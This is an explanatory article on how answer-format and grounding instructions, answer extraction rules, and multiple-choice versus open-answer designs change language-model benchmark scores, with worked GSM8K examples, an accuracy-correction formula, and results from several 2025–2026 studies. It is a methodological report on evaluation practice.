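# How answer-format and grounding instructions affect the scoring of language models on numeric and multiple-choice benchmarks

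## How a model's reply becomes a score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions, each stored with a reference answer that counts as correct. The model replies to each question in text, and a scoring program has to find the answer in the reply and compare it with the reference answer. The result is usually reported as accuracy, the share of questions the model got right.

An evaluation harness is the software that runs a benchmark, from sending out the questions to averaging the scores. *Lessons from the Trenches* (2024) presents one, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, and describes the problems it addresses. Models are sensitive to the details of an evaluation's set-up, which makes results hard to compare and reproduce. Some of those details depend on the type of answer. A multiple-choice question calls for an option letter, an arithmetic problem for a number, and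 a factual question often for a short phrase such as a name.

A format instruction is the part of a prompt that sets the form of the answer, such as "Reply with one number". A grounding instruction sets the information the model must base its answer on, such as "Use only the table below". Suppose a prompt includes both, and the table gives a town's population as 41,000, but the model learned a newer figure of 43,000 in training. The reply "43,000" follows the format instruction but breaks the grounding instruction. Unlike a format instruction, a grounding instruction can therefore change which answer is correct.

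### From question to reply

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are free-form numbers, as Epoch AI's *GSM8K* profile notes. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each. The question is how many dollars she makes per day. She sells nine eggs for $18, so the reference answer is `18`.

The model receives formatting instructions along with the question. In Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, an implementation from the UK's AI Security Institute, the prompt includes instructions to work step by step and to finish with a line that begins `ANSWER:`. The format instruction appears again after the question, with a note that the model need not use `\boxed`, a typesetting command that draws a frame round an answer. EvalScope, another harness, instead instructs the model to put its answer to the same benchmark's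 questions inside `\boxed{}`, where the scoring program can find it.

A model asked to work step by step writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) observe that this reasoning improves accuracy but makes the intended answer harder to extract. A worked reply to the duck question contains the numbers 16, 3, 4, 9, 2 and 18, and the scoring program has to pick out 18 as the answer.

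Many prompts also contain few-shot examples, which are solved questions placed before the real one. Inspect Evals includes ten by default and EvalScope includes four. A prompt with none is zero-shot. Models can copy the answer format from the examples as well as the method, so Molfese and colleagues put no format instruction in their few-shot prompts. In the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a task file sets all of this. The harness's *Task Configuration Reference* lists fields for the question template, the reference answer, the answer choices, the number of examples, and text that the harness writes at the start of the model's turn for the model to continue.

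Models trained for conversation also need a chat template, the markup that shows where each speaker's text begins and ends. The template can also include a default system message, a general instruction that precedes the user's text. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, points out that the default message of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, includes an instruction to put the final answer in `\boxed{}`. An evaluator who leaves that template unchanged therefore sends the model a format instruction even without writing one.

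The model then generates its reply token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one, until it stops or reaches the generation cap, the largest number of tokens that the harness allows. A low cap can cut the reply off before the answer appears. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with caps of 8 and 1,024 tokens and measured accuracies of 0.08 and 93.18 percent. (Some multiple-choice evaluations avoid generated text altogether and take the option letter to which the model gives the highest probability.)

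### From reply to score

The extractor is the rule, or sometimes a second model, that picks the final answer out of the reply. It is often a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. The example in lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* documentation matches the phrase "The answer is" followed by a number. For GSM8K, Lyu records two rules in the same harness. The strict rule takes the first number after the marker `####`. The marker comes from the dataset, whose worked solutions end with `####` and the answer in the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The flexible rule takes the last number-like string in the reply, and counts dollar signs, points and commas as parts of a number. In general, strict scoring accepts an answer only in the requested form, while lenient scoring accepts it wherever and however the model wrote it.

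The miss rate is the share of replies in which the extractor finds no answer. A miss is normally scored as incorrect. According to *Scorers*, part of the documentation for the AI Security Institute's Inspect harness, Inspect marks a reply incorrect when the required pattern is absent and also records an invalid response format as the reason. Anyone reading the logs can then tell a missing pattern from a wrong number.

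The next step, normalisation, removes differences in spelling or punctuation that should not affect the score. The matcher then checks whether the normalised answer equals the reference answer. The simplest matcher, exact match, requires the two strings to be identical. Hugging Face's *Exact Match* has options to ignore case, punctuation or chosen patterns before comparing, and an example in lm-evaluation-harness's *Scoring & Metrics* uses these options to remove commas and dollar signs. Other matchers compare numbers by value.

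The table applies these rules to three correct replies to the duck question. In the first three columns of results, the matcher compares text after removing only commas and dollar signs.

| Reply | Number after `####` | Number after "The answer is" | Last number-like string | Last number, compared by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `18` | missed | missed | accepted | accepted |
| `$18.00` | missed | missed | rejected as `18.00` | accepted |
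| `She sells 9 eggs. The answer is 18.` | missed | rejected as `18.` | rejected as `18.` | accepted |

A bare `18` is the correct form of reply when the prompt asks for one number, but any extractor that depends on a fixed phrase misses it. The reply `$18.00` passes the flexible extractor but fails at the matcher, because `18.00` and `18` are different strings. It would fail there even on a line that began with `ANSWER:`, as the prompt required. The reply written as a sentence fails because both patterns allow points within a number, so they capture the full stop along with the digits. A second pattern in the harness's documentation avoids this by requiring the last character to be a digit. Ignoring all punctuation would also fix the sentence, but it would turn `18.00` into `1800` and the wrong answer `1.8` into `18`. Inspect has a numeric option that strips currency signs and thousands separators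 and then compares values, which works for all three replies.

Other answer types need other rules. *EffGen* (2026), which presents a framework for running small models as agents, describes one evaluation that handled all the common ones:

- For numbers, it removed commas, rounded to two decimal places and accepted any difference below 0.01.
- For option letters, it accepted variants such as "a", "(A)" and "Option A", took the first letter if the answer contained several, and tried to match the text of the options if it contained none.
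- For short phrases, it dropped capitals, punctuation and articles before comparing, and as a fallback accepted answers within two character edits of the reference.

The fallback is generous. It would accept 1914 where the reference answer is 1912.

Finally, the harness averages the marks over all questions. The average depends on both the model and the scoring procedure, and Molfese and colleagues write accuracy as a function of the model and the extraction method. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) adds separate symbols for the prompt and generation settings, for the extraction rule, and for the final averaging, so that readers can tell which part changed between two scores. Verma scored one fixed set of replies with three extractors and got accuracies from 55 to 90 percent. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports that scores depend on the extraction rule for reasoning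 models too.

### True and measured accuracy

A short formula describes what these losses do to a score. Let a be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of its replies that give the correct answer in any form a careful human reader would recognise. Let r be the chance that the scoring program accepts a correct reply, and e the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Correct replies make up a share a of the total, and the program accepts a fraction r of them, which adds a·r to the score. Wrong replies make up the remaining 1 − a, and the program accepts a fraction e of those. Hence

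**measured accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·e**

A false rejection is a correct answer that the program scores as wrong, which happens to a fraction 1 − r of correct replies. A false acceptance is a wrong or missing answer that the program scores as correct, such as the `1.8` that loses its decimal point. Lyu describes another false acceptance, in which the extractor returned the whole reply when it found no box and the matcher compared only the first character, so a reply that opened with "Answer" counted as a choice of option A.

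The extractor and the matcher both affect r. If the extractor finds the answer in 90 percent of correct replies, and the matcher accepts 95 percent of those answers, then r is 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. Improving only the matcher cannot raise r above 0.90, because the matcher never receives the answers from the other 10 percent of correct replies.

Rogan and Gladen used the formula in 1978 to correct estimates from imperfect screening tests, where r is the test's sensitivity and 1 − e its specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the "classical misclassification relationship". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives it for language models that grade replies. The derivation requires only that the scorer either accepts or rejects each reply, so it also applies when the scorer is a regular expression.

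Lee and colleagues also show that measured accuracy is too high when the true accuracy a is below e / (e + 1 − r) and too low when a is above it. In their example, e is 0.3 and r is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.75. A model with a true accuracy of 0.50 would score 0.60, and one with a true accuracy of 0.90 would score 0.84.

For free-form numbers e should usually be small, since a wrong number seldom turns into the reference answer by accident. Setting e to zero leaves measured accuracy = a·r, which is enough to show how a ranking can go wrong. Take two invented models:

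| Model | True accuracy a | Acceptance of correct replies r | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.680 |
| Y | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.725 |

Model X answers six more questions in every hundred correctly, and the benchmark places it 4.5 points behind.

This could not happen if the two models shared the same r and e. Their measured accuracies would then differ by (r − e) times the difference in their true accuracies. As long as the program accepts correct replies more often than wrong ones, r − e is positive, so the gap shrinks but keeps its sign. With r at 0.85 for both, X would score 0.68 and Y 0.629. An extractor that rejects many correct replies, but has the same r and e for every model, lowers every score and leaves the ranking intact, apart from chance variation.

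When r differs, the order depends on the products of r and true accuracy. X stays ahead of Y only if the ratio of its r to Y's exceeds 0.74/0.80, or 0.925. If Y's r is 0.98, X needs an r of about 0.91. The margin is much smaller for closely matched models. With true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.79, the better model loses its lead once its r is 1.3 percent lower than the other model's.

Models format their final answers differently. Lyu gives an example in which a base model and a version of it with further training both correctly answered a question about average speed. The base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained version put the letter B in a box. An extractor that searches only for a box accepts the trained version's answer and misses the base model's.

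A single model's r can differ between languages. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that extraction failed on 97.99 percent of the Korean replies of Gemma-3-4B-It, a small open model, and on 13.33 percent of its English ones. Each failure counted as a wrong answer, so the model could not have scored much above 2 percent in Korean, however many questions it answered correctly. The researchers defended that rule because such failures partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language. That defence has some force when the benchmark is meant to test instruction-following or when other software needs the output in an exact form. But after the researchers improved the Korean extractor, the failure rate fell below 15 percent for every model, which suggests that most of the failed Gemma replies had contained a readable answer.

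An evaluator who knows r and e can calculate true accuracy as a = (measured accuracy − e) / (r − e), but the rates must be right for each model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested language models as graders on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On the biology questions, one grader's r − e was about 0.09 for replies from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for replies from Qwen 2.5 7B. In the harder of Fiedler's two main test subjects, a correction that assumed the same rates for both models ranked the weaker model higher, with an error margin that excluded a tie.

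## Choosing between listed options, a number and a short phrase

The duck question asks for a number, but a benchmark could also set it as multiple choice, with $9, $18, $35 and $40 as the options. A model could then answer correctly without first working out how many eggs Janet sells. Each egg sells for $2, so the total must be even, and 16 eggs cannot bring in more than $32, which leaves only $18. The model could also work backwards from an option by checking that $18 means nine eggs sold, which add up to 16 with the three eaten and the four baked. If it does neither, it still has a one in four chance of guessing correctly.

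Asking for a number without listing options largely closes these routes but makes scoring harder. The benchmark's author has to decide whether 2,500 metres matches a reference answer of 2.5 kilometres, and how far a rounded result may differ from the reference. A short phrase may also use a synonym or be more or less precise than the reference. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answered "the 15th century" when asked when the Azores were discovered. The reference answer was "Around 1427", so the answer was marked wrong, although 1427 is in the 15th century.

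Listing the options also changes the model's task. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) distinguish generating an answer from discriminating between answers. An open question can have many correct replies, if only because people can phrase the same answer in many ways. Multiple choice accepts only one, which makes scoring easy, but the prompt then contains the correct answer and the model only has to tell it apart from the wrong ones.

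### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share a of the questions and picks at random among k options on the rest. The formula for measured accuracy then has r = 1 and e = 1/k, and correcting a score s for those rates gives the standard correction for guessing:

**a = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)**

Corrected for guessing, a score of 70 percent on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60 percent. With ten options, the same score becomes 67 percent. The correction doesn't change which of two models ranks higher, because it uses the same constants for both.

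The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that knows 40 percent of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on the remaining questions scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5, which is again 70 percent. The correction again gives 60 percent, which is 20 points too high.

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain from eliminating options. They pooled the options from several questions about the same passage and asked the model to assign one to each question. On QuALITY, a reading benchmark, five questions with four options each made a pool of 20. Elimination helps less with a pool because an option that is easy to dismiss for one question may be plausible for another. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 95.5 percent with ordinary multiple choice to 92.3 percent with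 the pool, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 70.4 to 46.7 percent.

Part of each drop comes from the lower chance of a lucky guess, one in 20 instead of one in four. Correcting both scores for guessing leaves a drop of about 2 points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen. The longer prompt does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers kept the pool size but replaced the wrong options with correct answers from other groups, every text model scored at least as high on QuALITY as it did with ordinary multiple choice. However, all the models answered with little or no reasoning, and the points they gain by eliminating wrong options could differ when they reason at length.

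### Cues in the options

A language model can sometimes pick the correct option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose from the list of options alone, then tested it on lists it had not seen. On MMLU, a four-option benchmark covering 57 subjects, it reached 39 percent, where guessing gives 25. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it reached 41 percent, where guessing gives 10. On the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, it reached 83 percent.

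Two MMLU-Pro questions illustrate the cues. One asks for a change in entropy, and nine of its options end in the unit J/K while the correct one is 0 with no unit. In the other, the correct option lists six parts of a cell and every wrong option lists three. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options when MMLU-Pro's creators expanded the answer lists from four options to ten. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make such shortcuts more common.

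These accuracies measure how much information the options contain. A model that has not been trained on the options may use less of that information. Without this training, Qwen3-4B scored 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) ran a similar test on 27 models and 15 benchmarks, also without the training. Most models beat random guessing, and every reasoning model (one trained to write a chain of thought before answering) outscored all the other models. Qwen3-32B did best, at 13 points above chance.

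Raman and colleagues found that writing harder wrong options, a common remedy, is unreliable. After adjusting for the number of options, most models gained less from the options in MMLU-Pro than from those in MMLU. But reasoning models gained more from the options in MMLU-Pro than other models did from those in MMLU.

### The same problems with the options hidden

The most direct way to measure the effect of options is to set the same problems with and without them. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, did this with AtmosSci-Bench, an existing multiple-choice benchmark in atmospheric science. Its 670 problems come from 67 templates, each filled with ten sets of numbers. The model was either given four options and replied with a letter, or given none and had to write a Python function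 that computed the answer. The researchers ran the function and accepted a result within 5 percent of the reference answer.

They then tested whether guessing or near misses could explain the difference. They corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing and re-graded the computed answers with tolerances of 10 and 20 percent. The last column below is the corrected multiple-choice score minus the computed score at 20 percent tolerance.

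| Model | Options hidden, within 5% | Options hidden, within 10% | Options hidden, within 20% | Options shown | Options shown, corrected for guessing | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.9 | 94.5 | 92.7 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 55.7 | 88.5 | 84.7 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43.3 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 88.1 | 84.1 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 53.0 | 80.1 | 73.5 | 20.5 |
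| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 29.6 | 63.3 | 51.1 | 21.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.3 | 20.0 | 21.9 | 57.0 | 42.7 | 20.8 |

Quadrupling the tolerance added at most 3.4 points, so most of the wrong results were far from the reference. Some of the references were themselves wrong, though. An audit found defects in 19 of the 67 templates, and these hurt the computed answers more, because a model can still select a faulty listed answer but will rarely compute it. Without the defective templates, the gap fell to between 12 and 27 points for the three models that Ran and colleagues had tested in both forms themselves. (For the other three, they took the multiple-choice scores from the benchmark's creators, who had published them only for the full set.)

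Judging from the replies, the options seem to have helped models that miscalculated. Models often computed the same wrong value in both forms, but when the options were shown, they chose the nearest one. In the clearest cases, they wrote that their result was not on the list. Problems with several parts added to the gap, since a model could earn the mark by choosing the right letter even when it got one of the parts wrong.

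The comparison still has one confound, because hiding the options also meant that the model had to write a working program, which some models do badly. Ran and colleagues checked this by comparing programs with prose answers on 436 other problems, all without options. GPT-5.5 scored 90.8 percent with programs and 88.1 percent in prose, while DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 81.7 percent with programs and 83.1 percent in prose. Programming therefore probably explains little of the gap for these two models. The researchers did not run Qwen-2.5-72B in prose, and they treat the gaps of the weakest models as upper limits on the effect of the options.

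The form of the answer also changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V4-flash led GPT-5.5 by 8 points with the options shown and trailed it by 6 with them hidden. The order also reversed on the problems without defects, so faulty references do not explain the change.

Raman and colleagues found even larger differences across their 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they never saw them. Picking the option nearest to a computed answer explained only about 23 percent of the cases in which a reasoning model answered correctly only when given options. Rule-based grading of the free-text answers may have widened the gap by rejecting correct answers that were worded differently.

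An evaluator can also let the model reason before showing it the options. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice done this way remains a good proxy for free-text performance, at least for models that then choose without further reasoning. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested a version of this on three agents that search videos for evidence. Each agent saw the options only after it had finished searching. Across six benchmarks, its accuracy stayed within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice, so most of the benefit of the options came when the agent chose its answer. An agent that sees the options late can't use them to guide its search, but it can still eliminate some or pick the nearest one.

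### Open answers and answer matching

Removing the options from an existing benchmark can leave questions that nobody could answer as intended, such as "Which of the following is correct?" Other questions depend on the options less obviously, because the list shows how detailed the answer should be. On EgoSchema, a benchmark about long first-person videos, one agent in the study by Piercy and colleagues scored 81.0 percent with options. Without them, one language-model grader accepted 18.2 percent of its answers and another accepted 24.2 percent. But when a third procedure matched the same free-form answers to the nearest listed option, 72.8 percent matched the correct one. Many of the answers seem to have been roughly right but not complete or specific enough for the graders.

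Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching to score open answers. The model under test receives only the question and writes a free-form reply. A second language model then receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and decides whether the reply matches the reference. This second model does not have to solve the problem. *Eliminating Discriminative Shortcuts in Multiple Choice Evaluations with Answer Matching*, a version for an ICML 2025 workshop, compares this method with multiple choice and with a "judge" that grades replies without a reference answer.

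They first tested the methods on difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, where a rule-based program can check free-form answers reliably. They measured agreement with that program using Scott's π, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For replies from Qwen2.5-7B the results were:

| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
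| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as a matcher, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher, with the reference answer | 0.98 |

The figure for multiple choice is low because success on the multiple-choice version of a problem was a poor guide to whether the model could solve the open version, not because the scorer misread the letters. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the model succeeded only when given the options. DeepSeek-V3 did far better as a grader when it had the reference answer than when it did not.

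For questions answered in words, two of the researchers graded about 800 replies on each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models that compared replies with a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Models judging without a reference answer agreed less well with human grading, and multiple-choice scoring agreed least. When the frontier judges erred, they mostly accepted wrong answers.

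These results cover only questions suited to the method. The researchers kept a question if both of them thought it was specific enough to answer without options and had a single correct answer, allowing for differences in wording. That left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues say the filtering removed more than half of the questions overall and shifted the balance towards science and mathematics. Law, history and psychology lost many questions. An author who wants to cover those subjects with open answers would need to rewrite questions or list several acceptable answers for each.

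### One question in four forms

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite 11,842 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, rather than just deleting the options. Each question was turned into a true/false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open question. Each form had three paraphrases, and a model had to get at least two right to receive credit. The first row below shows the scores of GLM4-9B, a small open model, before any further training.

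| GLM4-9B | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 |
| After training on multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 |
| After training on all four forms | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 |

Much of the spread between the forms comes from guessing. Correcting the original true/false score for a one-in-two chance of guessing right gives 25 percent, about the same as for the fill-in and open questions. The multiple-choice score would still be 30 percent after correction if every question had four options, and some of the source benchmarks have ten, which calls for a smaller correction.

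GLM4-9B answered 76.7 percent of the questions correctly in at least one form but only 12.1 percent in all four. The first figure is inflated because random guessing would get about half of the true/false items right. The second may be somewhat low because some rewrites did not preserve the intended answer; human checkers judged this to be true of about 8 percent of a sample. A panel of three language models graded the fill-in and open answers, and the automatic scoring matched human judgments on 95 percent of a sample of 200 replies.

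The training results matter more when comparing two versions of a model. Further training on multiple choice raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points, left the open-answer score unchanged and lowered the fill-in score. A developer who tested only with multiple choice could mistake this for a gain in knowledge. Training on all four forms raised every score. A partial mixture of the four forms, with the same amount of data as the multiple-choice training, also improved the open and fill-in answers, so the difference was not just due to more training.

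Compression can cause losses that a multiple-choice test misses. Wen and colleagues removed half of the weights of Qwen3-8B and looked at questions that the full model had answered correctly both with and without options. Of these questions, the compressed model could answer 39 percent of the Swahili ones only when it had options, compared with 12 percent of the English ones. Some of these losses may be of precision rather than knowledge, as with "the 15th century".

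### The case for keeping options

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score because they need no rule for synonyms and no language model as grader. Once the program has found the option letter, two evaluators with the same replies will reach the same score.

Chandak and colleagues compared the total cost of evaluating 17 models and found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice. Models wrote longer replies when they had options, often because they solved the problem first and then went through the list when their answer was not on it. The shorter replies without options saved enough to cover the cost of the matcher. The comparison leaves out the human work of finding questions that make sense without options, or rewriting those that don't.

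Objectivity and reproducibility are stronger reasons. When Piercy and colleagues had two language models grade the same open answers, accuracy differed by up to 11.9 points between graders, which is as large as some of the differences between answer forms. Chandak and colleagues found that rankings were stable across three matchers. An evaluator can also keep using the same version of an open model. But Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could exploit the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores as a check.

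The evidence is mixed for another possible defence of listed options, that inflated scores do no harm if the ranking is right. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots answered 150 questions about the news with five options and again without any. Their accuracy was lower without options, but they ranked in the same order. But Chandak and colleagues found significant changes in rank on both of their benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash changed places in the environmental-science study. In the pooling experiments by Eltahir and colleagues, the rank correlation between ordinary and pooled multiple choice was 0.87 to 0.97 on four text benchmarks, but only 0.65 to 0.82 on three with images or video. Options may be good enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but they are unreliable for ranking models that score within a few points of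 each other.

Options do not always help the model. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compared multiple-choice and open answers to the same questions about audio recordings. Models succeeded only with options in 19 percent of cases and only without them in 6 percent. On one question, all five models answered correctly without options, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when they saw the list. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models did substantially better on HiToM, a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, without the options. When they saw the options, the models often searched for reasons to support one instead of working through the story. Where options lower scores in this way, subtracting a fixed allowance for their help would distort the results further.

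The choice therefore depends on how the score will be used. If users will ask a model to calculate quantities, the benchmark should require a number, and each question should state the unit and precision. If they will ask for names or facts, short phrases are a better test, provided that each question has one answer or a complete list of acceptable ones. Listed options suit tasks that consist of choosing from a list, such as assigning a document to one of several categories. They are also useful for rough comparisons and for questions that make no sense without them. In those cases, pooling options across questions can make elimination harder while keeping scoring exact, as long as the questions share a passage or topic and no option correctly answers more than one of them. Running the benchmark with the questions removed is another quick check, and accuracy well above 1/k means that the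 options need rewriting.

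## Wording the format instruction and what it does to the reply

The prompt has to specify the benchmark's answer form, such as a number, an option letter or a short phrase. The wording can change the score by affecting how much the model reasons before answering, and therefore its true accuracy, a. It can also affect whether the answer arrives in a form the extractor can find, and therefore r, the chance that the scoring program accepts a correct reply.

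In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested several wordings on four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly with MATH-Hard, a sample of 100 difficult competition problems with numerical answers. Some prompts asked for JSON, such as `{"answer": 18}`. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to put their final answer inside `\boxed{}`. The table compares wordings from both studies.

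| Instruction | Models and questions | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step, then give your final numerical answer" | GPT-4o-mini, MATH-Hard | 752 tokens, 60% correct |
| Any valid JSON, set through the provider's interface | GPT-4o-mini, MATH-Hard | 436 tokens, 51% correct |
| `Respond with ONLY this JSON: {"answer": <number>}` | GPT-4o, MATH-Hard | 17% correct (56% with step-by-step prompt) |
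| JSON with a "reasoning" field before the answer | GPT-4o, MATH-Hard | 59% correct |
| "give your final answer as a single letter (A–J)" | Two Claude models, MMLU-Pro | Median of 4 tokens for one, 392 for the other |
| Boxed answer, no mention of working | 29 open-weight models, GSM8K | Practically all longer than 16 tokens |
| Boxed answer only, without any working | 29 open-weight models, GSM8K | 43% longer than 16 tokens |
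| The same, with working forbidden "under any circumstances" | 29 open-weight models, GSM8K | 33% longer than 16 tokens |

The request for a letter came at the end of a chain-of-thought prompt. On the questions that both Claude models answered correctly, Sonnet 4.6 usually wrote little more than the letter, while Haiku 4.5 worked through the problem first. The instruction to return only an answer field cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 39 points, but Haiku scored 90 percent with it, slightly more than with the step-by-step prompt. Haiku probably wrote its working outside the JSON object despite the word "ONLY".

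For names and facts, a common wording is "Answer using a single word or phrase". It limits the length but does not specify how precise the answer should be, so "the 15th century" satisfies it. Length is also a weaker sign of reasoning here, because some names are long. Ariel and colleagues asked for short answers on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. About 37 percent of the answers were longer than 16 tokens, but only 2 percent were longer than 64.

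The requested format can change even a one-word answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared replies in prose with replies in a format such as JSON, using open requests like "Name a tree". In the structured format, answers moved on average towards the most common choices, although only six of the 44 models showed a clear shift individually. These requests have no reference answer, so the results are evidence about word choice, not accuracy.

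### Asking for the answer alone

Researchers often measure how much a chain of thought helps by subtracting a model's accuracy when it answers directly from its accuracy when it reasons first. This assumes that a model asked for a direct answer gives one. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning anyway.

The researchers obtained direct answers in two ways. For a requested answer, they prompted the model to give the final answer without working. For a forced answer, they also started the model's turn with the opening of the box, `\boxed{`, and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens. They called a requested answer long if it exceeded that limit.

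Long answers made up 43 percent of the requested answers on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 32 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0 to 100 percent across models. A language model checked a sample of 2,525 requested answers for steps that the question did not state. It found them in at most 1 percent of the short answers, but in 63 percent of the long ones on GSM8K and 68 percent on MATH-500. Most of the other long answers only added text such as a restatement of the question.

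This unrequested reasoning raised accuracy. On MATH-500, long requested answers were correct 38.0 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for forced answers and 46.9 percent for chain-of-thought answers to the same questions. Rewording only the sentence that asked for the final answer changed the result. Under four wordings, average requested accuracy on GSM8K exceeded forced accuracy by 7, 8, 13 and 18 points, while forced accuracy hardly changed.

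Asking for the answer alone can make two models look equal even when they differ greatly in what they can do without written reasoning. On GSM8K, two of the larger models in the study, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.1 70B, scored 56.5 and 56.4 percent when asked for the answer alone, with lenient scoring. But Llama wrote a long answer for 41 percent of the questions, while Mistral Large 3 almost never did. When the researchers forced the answers, Mistral Large 3 scored 56.2 percent and Llama scored 34.5 percent.

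Let w be a model's share of long answers, C its chain-of-thought accuracy and F its forced accuracy. If long answers score like chain-of-thought answers and short ones like forced answers, the gain measured against requested answers should be

**(1 − w) × (C − F)**

Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, gave long answers to 79 percent of the numeric MATH-500 questions. Its chain-of-thought accuracy was 16.0 points above its forced accuracy, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over its requested answers, compared with a measured gain of 2.7. In about one in five pairs of models across the panel, switching between requested and forced answers changed which model gained more from reasoning. The correction removed most of these reversals on MATH-500 and fewer on GSM8K, and it did not help on HotpotQA.

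Forcing an answer can itself change a model's accuracy. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote almost no working when asked for a direct answer, yet its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 36.2 to 50.7 percent when the researchers started the answer box for it. An evaluator who expects users to request bare answers should therefore test the model by requesting them rather than forcing them, and report w alongside the score. Calculating w requires only the lengths of the replies.

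Few-shot examples also act as an instruction about length. When Ariel and colleagues put five questions with bare answers before the test question, the share of long answers on GSM8K fell from 43.7 to 4.0 percent, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. With forced answers, which left the models no room to reason, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The examples seem to have helped the models slightly while discouraging the reasoning that would have helped them more.

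### Missing, empty and copied boxes

A box gives the extractor a clear target if the model writes one. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a large open-weight model, gave a bare answer without the requested box in 31,129 of 38,251 direct replies on GSM8K, or 81 percent. These replies were typically three tokens long. The model's accuracy was 11.4 percent under strict scoring and 40.2 percent under lenient scoring.

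The model could follow the box instruction. When asked to reason first, it scored 96.8 percent under strict scoring and 97.0 under lenient scoring, so it must have boxed nearly all its correct answers. It may have interpreted the request for "only the final answer" as excluding the box as well as the reasoning. Under strict scoring, chain of thought would appear to raise this model's score by 85 points, 28 more than under lenient scoring.

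Some replies contained a box with no answer in it. When the researchers gave DeepSeek V4.1-Flash five solved examples from BIG-Bench Hard and an already opened box, it left the box without an answer in 20.0 percent of its replies. On HotpotQA, the panel of smaller models copied the placeholder from the instruction, `\boxed{<answer>}`, in 5.5 percent of direct replies, usually after giving the real answer. Another 20.1 percent contained no usable box. An extractor that takes the last box would return the placeholder instead of the answer before it, so the lenient scorer skipped placeholders and searched the rest of the reply.

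Examples can teach the required form better than a description does. On BIG-Bench Hard, five examples raised the share of replies in the required form from 56 to 99 percent. Strict accuracy rose by 21.7 points, but lenient accuracy rose by only 1.4, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from more replies being in the required form.

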